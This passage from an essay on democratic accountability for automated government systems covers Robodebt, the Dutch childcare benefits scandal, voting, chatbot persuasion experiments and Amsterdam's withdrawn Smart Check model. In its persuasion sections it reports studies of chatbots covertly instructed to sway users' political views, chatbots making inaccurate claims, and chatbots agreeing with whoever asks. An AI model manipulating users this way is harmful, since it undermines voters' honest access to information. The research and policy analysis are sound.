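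Suppose a woman has no job from July to December. She truthfully reports no earnings and receives benefits for 13 fortnights. In January she finds work, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 by the end of June. She owes nothing. But Robodebt would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If earning A$1,000 a fortnight would have cut each payment by A$400, she would receive a bill for A$5,200.

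The department then left her to prove the figure wrong. Some claims went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people needed payslips from employers they had left long before. Anyone who didn't reply got a demand for the money. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people didn't respond. The department had found in its own analysis in 2014 that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. Both figures come from an official summary of a later royal commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

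Averaging can work for someone with a steady wage, and staff had occasionally used it before when they had other evidence of regular income. An expert who advised the royal commission points out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to get a wrong result, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme. The government had budgeted to save almost A$4.8 billion but, by the royal commission's estimate, saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million. It has since agreed to pay more compensation.

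| Check | First triggered | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' legal advice | 2014 | Officials removed the word "averaging" from the proposal but kept the method |
| Frontline staff | Early 2016 | Nothing |
| Tribunal | 2016 | Only the debts of people who appealed |
| Parliament | 2016 | Nothing that ended averaging, despite a Senate inquiry |
| Press | December 2016 | A partial pause in 2017, and a manual step before averaging |
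| Ombudsman | January 2017 | Practical improvements, and a report that ministers used to defend the scheme |
| Court | February 2019 | The government asked its top lawyer for an opinion, and stopped relying on averaging in November |
| Election | May 2019 | Nothing at first, but a new government elected in May 2022 set up the royal commission |
| Public inquiry | August 2022 | Findings against individuals, 57 recommendations and evidence for a larger settlement |

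### Good advice, badly used

Government lawyers identified the legal problem before the first debt letter went out, but they had no way to make the cabinet read their advice. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with that law. An official there strongly advised against the plan in January 2015. The Department of Human Services responded by deleting the words "averaging" and "smoothing" and any mention of the need for new legislation from its draft. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved a proposal stating that there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

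The independent member of parliament Andrew Wilkie recalls raising the alarm in 2016 after hearing from distressed constituents (Wilkie 2023). By the end of that year the press was reporting many similar stories. The department paused the online system and made improvements, including a manual step before it used averaging. But over the next three financial years, between about 52% and 66% of debts still relied on averaging. Staff who followed their instructions perfectly still produced unlawful debts, because the rule itself was unlawful. Planting errors in officials' files to test whether reviewers were paying attention wouldn't have exposed this problem. The minister, Alan Tudge, also used information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism, which the royal commission called an abuse of power.

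The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked both departments for their legal advice. Social Services first withheld its 2014 opinion, then sent it with a newer one that reached the opposite conclusion, and falsely said that Human Services had changed the scheme in between. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and ministers quoted the report for the next two years. The investigation improved some letters and procedures, but it probably also prolonged the scheme. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section on the scheme's legality for a follow-up report, then removed it after the head of Human Services wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain".

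### Why early tribunal losses didn't stop it

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set the department's decision aside. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and told the department to use fortnightly pay records instead. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appeal, but the department kept using averaged data for another 32 months.

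A ruling at the tribunal's first level decided only one person's debt. Hearings there were private, and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions in these cases. An appeal to the second level would have made the argument public, so it was safer for the department to accept a loss than to appeal. Carney, a law professor, later accused the government of having "gamed" the tribunal. He counted 220 first-level rulings against Robodebt and found that the government had appealed none of them, according to the University of Sydney (2023). However, the official summary mentions one appeal that officials discontinued in 2018, after a department lawyer noted that it would make the question of illegality public.

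The department also didn't tell other tribunal members about the rulings, so each claimant had to make the argument from scratch, and some lost. Officials then treated the mixed results as permission to carry on. The royal commission doubted that the department's main reason for not appealing was to spare poor claimants more stress, though that can be a good reason.

The department's 220 tribunal losses were also few compared with the more than 400,000 people affected, about one for every 1,800. Cancelling a debt after each loss cost the department little and removed a determined opponent who might otherwise have gone to court. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish important first-level decisions on social security. Had the tribunal published such decisions in 2017, a journalist could have counted the losses.

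The courts were harder to avoid because they sit in public. Madeleine Masterton sued on 4 February 2019, and officials recalculated her debt five days later. The government tried to end her case, and then a similar one by Deanna Amato, without a ruling on averaging. But to defend itself it had to ask its lawyers whether averaging was lawful. In March they advised in a draft opinion that Masterton had good prospects of winning. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging was unlawful. The minister heard of this only on 29 October, and announced on 19 November that the department would no longer raise debts solely by averaging.

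### The Dutch scandal: small mistakes, huge debts

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks their entitlement afterwards. Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years, if a mother received €10,000 in benefits, owed €1,000 of the bill herself and could prove that she had paid only €900, the tax office demanded all €10,000 back. A proportionate rule might have taken back only a small part of the benefit, but the highest administrative court upheld the tax office's interpretation of the law.

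From 2012 the tax office treated parents as fraudsters for filling in documents incorrectly (NL Times, 2020), and it considered dual nationality suspicious. A computer model scored applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. The model was trained on earlier applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also used nationality in fraud investigations outside the model.

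The model affected who came under suspicion, and the rule determined how much they had to repay. Even with a perfectly fair model, the same rule would still have ruined families, although the families affected would have been a more representative group.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019, and admitted singling out 11,000 people for extra scrutiny. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother, Gerda, whom the office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. Penalties raised the family's debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The second article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the first puts the number at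 over 1,600. Neither number measures how many of these children would have stayed at home without the debts.

| Check | First triggered | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' legal advice | March 2017 | Nothing at the time |
| Ombudsman | August 2017 | It recommended compensation for about 230 families, who waited more than two years |
| Press | September 2018 | The scandal became national news, and members of parliament got material for questions |
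| Parliament | By 2019 | A junior minister resigned in December 2019, and the cabinet in January 2021 |
| Highest administrative court | Years of rulings for the tax office, reversed in October 2019 | The office could no longer reclaim everything without considering whether this was proportionate |
| Data protection authority | Findings in July 2020 | An official finding of discrimination, and later a fine |
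| Election | March 2021 | The prime minister's party came first again |
| Full parliamentary inquiry | February 2022 | Recommendations in February 2024 |

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and parliament didn't see the memo until October 2020. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

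*Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and justice", 2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' full inquiry, blames every branch of the state. It concludes that the cabinet and parliament fell short, agencies broke the law and administrative judges failed to protect people. It also finds that politicians and journalists had driven the tough fraud policy, so the press and parliament exposed a scandal they had helped create. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions when ministers' answers didn't make sense, but the rule they were attacking came from a law parliament had passed.

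Mistakes continued during the compensation scheme. In June, NL Times (2026) reported that the newspaper NRC had found about 20,000 parents who were wrongly compensated. Officials had assumed that the tax office's records of its letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said that a letter never arrived. The ministry replied that it couldn't establish the number without reassessing every file. Believing the parents was probably the decent choice after years of treating them as liars. But the poor records that had made it hard for innocent parents to defend themselves now made it hard to tell who deserved compensation.

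### How quickly did each check act?

In Australia, averaging ended about five years after the first legal warning. The tribunal first ruled against averaged debts about three years before the end, and the press and the Ombudsman took up the matter almost as early. Masterton sued only nine months before averaging ended. The court therefore seems much faster than the other checks, but her case came last, and her lawyers could draw on years of criticism, including an article Carney published in 2018. If someone had sued in 2016, a judge might have heard the case without that help.

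In the Netherlands, the court supported the tax office for years and changed its mind only after the press and parliament had taken up the parents' cause. Omtzigt and Leijten got further than their Australian counterparts, partly because journalists kept finding documents for them to ask about. Both cases fit O'Donnell's observation that state bodies seldom achieve much alone. People noticed the problem early, but they could only advise or complain, and those who could stop it heard late or didn't want to listen.

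Financial incentives made both governments less willing to listen. Australia's government had already counted the projected savings in its budget, so stopping Robodebt would have left a gap to fill. The Dutch inquiry describes "perverse incentives" for agencies, which justified their fraud work by the money it recovered and so had a reason to find more fraud.

These two cases can't show how often early checks succeed. If a lawyer persuades a minister to drop a bad system before it starts, there are no victims and nobody holds an inquiry. Countries may have avoided other failures like Robodebt this way without the public ever hearing about it.

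### Who paid a price?

Scott Morrison took the Robodebt proposal to cabinet in 2015 as social services minister. He became prime minister in 2018 and won the May 2019 election after more than two years of press criticism of the scheme. In June 2020 he apologised for it, according to a staff briefing by Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024). He lost office in May 2022. His opponents had promised a royal commission during the campaign, but voters had many other reasons to want a change, so the result doesn't show that he lost because of Robodebt.

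The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question about the law. It referred him and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The case was reopened after an inspector found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 the NACC concluded that two of the officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled colleagues in the other department while preparing the cabinet submission, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared Morrison and the other three officials of corruption.

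Neither official will face a criminal trial over this investigation's findings, because their key admissions aren't admissible in criminal proceedings and the commission judged the remaining evidence too weak. The power to make officials answer questions helps an inquiry establish the truth but can make punishment harder. Felicity de Somerville, who had A$11,500 taken from her bank account by the government without warning, called the outcome "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). Australia's public service commissioner had separately found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials broke the code of conduct, but could not demote or dismiss those who had already left.

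Taxpayers have paid more for robodebt than anyone responsible for it. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share it (The New Daily, 2026), an average of A$3,800 each. The larger assessed payments won't begin until mid-2028. An earlier settlement paid out about A$112 million but, according to SBS, didn't take account of what the royal commission later uncovered. The inquiry therefore helped victims financially, though it began almost three years after the government stopped averaging incomes.

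In the Netherlands, Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, resigned in December 2019. A parliamentary report a year later described an "unprecedented injustice", and the whole cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on 15 January 2021. The penalty was less severe than it looked, because an election was due in March anyway and Rutte stayed on as caretaker. His party, the VVD, came first again with 34 seats, one more than before, while Leijten's Socialist Party fell from 14 seats to nine. The election took place during the pandemic, and seat totals can't show how many people changed their vote because of the scandal. Still, Rutte led the next government too. Prosecutors had decided in January 2021 not to pursue the tax office for discrimination.

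The politicians whose careers most obviously suffered had less power than Rutte or were no longer in government. Besides Snel, they included Lodewijk Asscher, who gave up the leadership of the opposition Labour Party because he had been social affairs minister in an earlier cabinet.

### What carries over to language models?

Most of what went wrong had little to do with the software. Australian officials concealed legal advice by editing a document, and they could do the same with advice about a language model. The Dutch rule would have been just as harsh if clerks had applied it by hand. Better AI wouldn't have prevented either failure, and a lawyer who warned that a model-based scheme was illegal would still need access to the cabinet.

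But Robodebt's fault was unusually easy to demonstrate. Anyone with a calculator and a year of payslips could reproduce the wrong answer, and the same fault affected everyone whose debt rested on averaging, so one legal opinion could end the practice for hundreds of thousands of people. A language model that reads whole files might refuse Joan Pell's disability claim over missed appointments and her neighbour's over a phrase in a doctor's letter. If Joan challenged her refusal and won, the benefits office could truthfully say that her neighbour's case was different. The royal commission warned that future systems could do even more harm because of the "speed and scale" of AI and because it would be difficult to find out where it had failed.

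The Dutch risk model is a closer comparison for language models, because it too learned from earlier cases and gave officials a result to act on. A rejected parent couldn't have discovered from a letter that the model used nationality as an input. A regulator with the power to inspect the system had to establish this. Such inspectors will probably matter more for language models than they did for Robodebt, where the victims could work out the error themselves.

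Advice to ministers is even harder to check, because a decision such as dropping Westhaven's clinic leaves few identifiable victims. No one would bring tribunal appeals like those Carney heard, a lawsuit like Masterton's or a class action, and the press and the ombudsman would have far fewer complaints to investigate.

The remaining checks would be officials' own advice, parliament and elections. In Australia, none of these stopped income averaging. In the Netherlands, parliament forced resignations, but only after parents and journalists had shown it what was happening. The royal commission recommended that Australia consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could act without waiting for a victim to complain, and it could also be allowed to review the advice ministers receive. Like the Ombudsman in 2017, it would still depend on officials to hand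 over the right documents.

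## Can voters remove an AI that steers the ruling party?

Voters can hold a government accountable for a decision even when there is no identifiable victim to challenge it in court. If the health ministry drops Westhaven's clinic on its AI system's advice, perhaps nobody can sue, but the town's voters can vote against the government. They can't vote out the system itself, so its role ends only if ministers stop using it for fear of losing the election, or if the party that replaces them stops using it.

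### Judging a government by its record

Political scientists call voting on a government's past results retrospective voting. In 1986 John Ferejohn published a model of how such voting can make politicians work harder. The office-holder knows how hard the circumstances are and decides how much effort to make. Voters see only the result, and they re-elect her if it meets a standard they have set. She works to meet the standard if it is within reach and another term is worth the effort. If the standard is too low she does the minimum, and if it is impossibly high she gives up because she expects to lose.

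Voters in this model don't need to know where a decision came from. Suppose voters in Westhaven will re-elect the government only if ambulances reach patients within 20 minutes. The health minister then has a reason to check her AI system's advice, and to replace the system if it keeps getting journey times wrong.

James Fearon argued in 1999 that voters mainly try to choose good politicians rather than punish bad ones. In Ferejohn's model, voters can punish an incumbent because any challenger would be just as good. Once candidates differ even slightly, voters do better to pick whoever seems likely to govern well next, so a threat to punish the incumbent regardless is not believable. The source of a decision matters to voters who choose this way, because they learn a good deal about a minister from a bad closure she chose herself and less if she followed a system that the supplier has since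 replaced, although they do learn that she trusted it.

To hold a government accountable, voters have to connect results with it. In 1993 Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared elections in 19 industrial democracies and found that the state of the economy affected the governing parties' vote more where responsibility was clear. Responsibility was clearest where one united party had a majority. Coalition partners, strong committees and an upper house under opposition control all made it less clear. An AI adviser might blur responsibility in the same way, and voters could not punish it as they can a coalition partner.

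### Does "the AI advised it" work as an excuse?

Experiments suggest that following an AI's advice is a poor excuse for a bad decision, though none involved a party seeking re-election. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison.

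People blamed a judge who followed the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about nine points on a 100-point scale, though the researchers had expected them to blame that judge less. They blamed a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver about six points more. People also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce how much they blamed the judge. Neither following nor rejecting the advice changed how likely people were to vote for the judge.

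In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, so the safest conclusion is that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. A possible reason is that participants who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment assigned more blame. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". If voters react to ministers in the same way, an opposition party could gain by persuading them that a minister lets a machine decide, whether or not that is true.

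*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) also found that participants, 2,483 people in the Netherlands, held public bodies as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But participants assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. That gives a government a reason to buy its AI system rather than build one, even though a system it built would be easier to inspect.

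Other results are less reassuring. When people judged biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, they held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed. Advice from a human reduced blame by about the same amount, so an AI seems to give decision-makers about as good an excuse as a human adviser does.

All these participants read about a single bad outcome with an obvious decision-maker. In a real election, voters judge hundreds of decisions at once, and ministers can repeat an excuse for months. Voters may also keep a government they do hold responsible, as the Dutch election of 2021 suggests, because they like its other policies or distrust its opponents.

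### When both parties ask the same adviser

Voting a government out changes less if its opponents use the same AI system. Suppose two parties receive the same advice on 100 decisions, and each rejects it on 20. Even if they never reject the same advice, both follow it on the other 60 decisions. At least 60 decisions are therefore the same whichever party wins.

If two parties each reject the AI's advice on 20 of 100 decisions and follow it on the rest, they agree on at least 60. If they reject it on the same 20, they agree on at least 80. If those 20 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether to close a hospital, they agree on all 100, because rejecting the advice leaves only one alternative.

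The result is weaker if the parties use different systems. Suppose the opposition switches to a supplier whose system gives the same advice as the first on only 70 of the 100 decisions. The parties can now differ on up to 70 decisions: 20 where the governing party rejects its advice, 20 where the opposition rejects its own, and 30 where the systems gave different advice. They must still agree on at least 30.

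| Decisions on which each party follows its system | Minimum that are the same with one shared system | Minimum with two systems that agree on 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90 | 60 |
| 80 | 60 | 30 |
| 65 | 30 | 0 |

Two parties can also get different advice from one system by asking it different questions, as South Korea's politicians did with Gemini. A party that asks how to save money on small hospitals will get different suggestions from one that asks how to keep those hospitals' emergency wards open. This gives voters more of a choice. But if the answers differ only because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking, the advice mostly repeats what each party already thought.

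The figure of 60 also overstates what voters lose, because rival parties agree on a great deal without any AI. Civil servants give much the same advice to whoever is in office, and parties don't campaign on technical details such as the specifications for ambulance tyres. If 50 of the 60 decisions would have been the same anyway, the shared system has removed ten choices. Voters might not miss them if they were all about such details, but they probably would if one were whether rural towns should have hospitals.

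In Ferejohn's model, if both parties share a system and would govern alike, voters lose nothing by removing the incumbent, so their threat to do so is credible. That threat may push the minister to check the system's advice properly. If it doesn't, Westhaven's voters can replace the minister but will still get the same closure list. Voters in Fearon's model are worse off still, because they want to choose the better party and the parties differ less. Voters can still punish politicians for using the system badly, but to end its use they need a party that promises to govern without it and is able to.

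### AI on the ballot

Voters have had a few chances to openly choose an AI, and hardly any have done so. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to leave the decisions to VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person qualified to vote can hold office. Local officials let Miller run, but under his own name. Before the vote, OpenAI shut off the chatbot for breaking its rules against political campaigning. Miller got 327 of about 11,000 votes in the August primary.

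That July, the businessman Steve Endacott had stood for the British Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Residents could discuss policy with an AI version of him at any hour, and a panel of local people would vote on the resulting proposals. Endacott would have held the seat himself, and he promised to vote in Parliament as the panel decided. He came last, with 179 votes.

An artists' collective and a technology foundation set up Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. They trained the chatbot on the programmes of Danish fringe parties, hoping to appeal to people who don't vote. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to stand in that year's election, but it had about a dozen a few weeks before polling day and didn't make the ballot. It has continued mainly as an art project.

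The Japanese party Path to Rebirth had a more promising start. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had come second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo with more than 1.6 million votes, according to Tokyo Weekender. But all 42 of the party's candidates lost in the Tokyo assembly election of June 2025, and all ten of its candidates lost in the national upper house election a month later. Ishimaru quit, and Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, won the contest to succeed him. In September, Okumura announced that the party's real leader would be an AI with a penguin avatar. According to Ukrainian News' *Japanese party plans to appoint AI in form of penguin as its leader*, the law requires a party's official representative to be human, so Okumura became leader in name and called himself the AI's assistant.

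The penguin's planned role was narrower than its title suggests. According to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, it would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among its members, but would not dictate their political activities. When Okumura made the announcement, the party had not settled when or how the AI would start. The 52 defeats came before the penguin, so they are not evidence of what voters think of it. Its role in sharing out money still matters, because funding can determine which candidates the public hears from, and only the party's members could object to how the money was shared.

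Another Japanese party, Team Mirai, uses AI heavily but is led by people. It uses AI to collect and sort the public's comments on its policies, and its politicians decide what to do about them. Its founder, the engineer Takahiro Anno, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered voters' questions, and came fifth with more than 150,000 votes. He won a seat in the upper house in July 2025, and the party won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

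Both parties began in 2025 and appealed to voters tired of established parties, but they differed in too many other ways to credit Team Mirai's success to human leadership. For instance, Team Mirai had a platform, while Path to Rebirth let members set their own agendas. The contrast does fit survey evidence from Britain and Japan. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in both countries are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions to it.

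The few votes for AI candidates in Cheyenne and Brighton are weaker evidence of voter resistance to AI, because unknown candidates usually do badly. A large party that relied on AI would also be unlikely to advertise it, and could win on tax and schools while few voters knew about the system.

People can also use AI to influence an election without nominating it for office. In September 2026 the activist Aaron Day launched StarkFreedom, an American campaign group that planned to spend up to $2.5 million on third-party candidates in four Senate races, hoping to take votes from Republicans. *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that AI would handle the group's research, polling, legal drafting and campaign content. Day chose the aim himself, but voters could not remove him or his software because neither was on the ballot.

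### How far can a chatbot move voters?

Westhaven's residents might use a health ministry chatbot to book appointments. If a resident asks it why the nearest hospital is now two bus rides away, her answer comes from a system controlled by the government she is about to vote on. Whether this makes the election unfair depends partly on how much such conversations change people's minds.

In a large study published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards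 Trump. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later and, for comparison, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

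The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. It used 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Tailoring arguments to the individual moved opinions by less than one additional point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

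Nearly 30% of the factual claims in those most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling one model to invent facts didn't make it more convincing. More likely, a model that has to produce 20 or more claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. A ministry that tuned its chatbot to persuade people could therefore mislead them even if nobody intended to.

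Persuasive technology is also cheap enough for opposition parties to afford, which should help them. The same researchers used a second model to score at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, then sent the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

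A party can win votes by getting its supporters to act as well as by changing opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on causes such as nuclear disarmament. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed the most minds weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A governing party might therefore gain more by using a chatbot to get its own supporters to the polls than by arguing with its opponents. However, voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

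### What happens outside the laboratory

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks for several weeks. For some of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

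The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the secret persuasion would have moved support by one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

The main obstacle was getting basic income to come up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased assistant had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to everyone's app, but by the end 40% still hadn't encountered the subject. This is good evidence against the fear that a general-purpose assistant could quietly change a country's politics through small talk.

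This is less reassuring about a government's own services. People rarely ask an assistant about basic income, but they often ask a health chatbot about hospitals. Westhaven's residents would give the ministry a natural opening to defend the closure every time they tried to book an appointment. No experiment seems to have tested persuasion in that setting.

People also bring up politics with chatbots themselves before an election. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their choice. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 adults that found evidence this use is growing.

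As a rough calculation, 13% of an electorate of a million is 130,000 people. Suppose they all consult a chatbot the government controls, half of them oppose the government, and the chatbot shifts those opponents' votes by ten percentage points, as in Canada and Poland. The government gains 6,500 votes, or about 2,200 if only a third of the effect lasts until polling day. These assumptions overstate the chatbot's influence, since many people would use a different one or ignore its answer. But even a much smaller effect could decide a close race. Maggie Hassan won her New Hampshire Senate seat by 1,017 votes in 2016, as Griffiths recalls.

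### What the opposition can and can't match

Opponents can warn voters that the government's chatbot is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested such a warning on 2,144 Americans, each of whom held a belief that most academic economists reject. ChatGPT then tried to correct that belief. People who had read that the model was biased against their party changed their minds 28% less than people who had read nothing, and they wrote more and argued back more. The warning also lowered their support for politicians using AI to find information about policy, so it could hurt both the chatbot and a government that relies on AI.

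However, most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning. The warning also made a chatbot that was correcting mistakes less persuasive, so a party could use the same warning to stop people believing accurate figures about hospital waiting times. If every party accused every chatbot of bias, it would become harder to inform voters as well as to mislead them.

An opposition party can build its own chatbot and instruct it to argue that Westhaven should have kept its hospital. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns in the 2026 American midterms were already experimenting with AI text messages, some of them meant to persuade. But the government has a more dependable audience, because people must use its services whatever they think of it, and they can ignore a party's text message more easily than the system that books their scans.

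The government also has the ministry's data and the system that advises it. Suppose the health minister announces three weeks before the election that, according to the system's forecast, reopening Westhaven's hospital would cause 40 more deaths a year elsewhere. Her opponents can ask a commercial model the same question, but they can't give it the patient records or see the instructions used to produce her forecast. They could demand both, and a court or auditor might eventually agree, but probably not before the election.

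## What would let citizens suspend or replace the system?

Westhaven's next election may be three years away, and whoever wins it may keep the AI system that closed the hospital. Residents who want to act sooner need the power to have the system suspended, replaced or banned.

Removing the system requires four things. A minister, a court or some other body needs the legal power to order it. Citizens need a way to oblige that body to act, because a minister who likes the system won't remove it unprompted. Engineers need a way to stop the system without also stopping the payments or bookings that run through it. Finally, people or another system must be able to take over the work, which is hard if the ministry has dismissed its analysts.

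### How Amsterdam dropped its welfare model

Amsterdam withdrew an AI model called Smart Check in 2023 after trying it on real people. The model scored welfare applications and flagged those that might contain mistakes or fraud. An investigator could then demand the applicant's bank statements or visit their home. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, describes careful preparation. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnic background, and the designers chose a type of algorithm that people can inspect.

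The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Engineers then changed how much different past cases counted in training, and most of that gap disappeared. But when the city used the model on live applications in the summer of 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations that found more problems, but the main result was more investigations, which were about as likely to find a problem as before.

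The city's own evaluation was more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but it couldn't establish whether the model discriminated. It is hard to say who is right, because the model completely replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no current staff decisions to compare it with.

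Amsterdam's results also show why a law that lets citizens remove a biased system has to specify in advance how bias is measured. Otherwise, a ministry can cite whichever measure its system passes. The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which looks like bias against non-Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch.

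Citizens objected to Smart Check early but couldn't stop it. In March 2022 the city's participation council, a body of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives, advised the city to abandon the model. The developers removed some variables that might discriminate and went ahead with the pilot. In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the project, also recommended ending it. Later that month Alderman Groot Wassink, a member of the city's executive, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The participation council ceased to exist that same year.

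The alderman had to overrule people who believed in the project. The Pulitzer Center reports that the consultant who managed the pilot had been excited about its potential to remove bias. But stopping the pilot was easy in practice, because it had lasted only a few months and the staff who used to screen applications could presumably do it again. A similar model in Utrecht was in use for little more than a year, until March 2022, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, so neither city had to withdraw a system that officials had relied on for five years.

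### Ways to force a stop

Citizens and their representatives could use several mechanisms to stop a system, but none of them meets all four requirements.

| Mechanism | Who can order a stop? | Can citizens trigger it? | Does it help to switch the system off? | Does it help someone to take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date in the authorising law | Parliament, in advance | They don't need to, since the date arrives anyway | It gives engineers a deadline | It gives the ministry time to prepare |
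| Suspension during a court case | A court | Yes, if they have standing | No | No |
| Ombudsman with stop powers | The ombudsman | They can complain | Only if she can inspect the system | Only if she can demand a plan |
| Citizen-initiated referendum | Voters, if the result is binding | Yes, with enough signatures | No | The campaign gives months of warning |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually nobody | Rarely, since governments convene most of them | No | No |
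| Opposition access to the system | Nobody | No | No | The next government learns what it must replace |
| Contract that allows a change of supplier | The ministry | No | Yes | Yes, if another supplier is ready |

An expiry date is useful because the system ends unless a majority votes to renew it, so its opponents don't have to act to end it. A government could abuse this by attaching the renewal to a budget that its members can't vote down. An opposition that controls the upper house could also abuse it by refusing to renew a useful system until it gets an unrelated concession.

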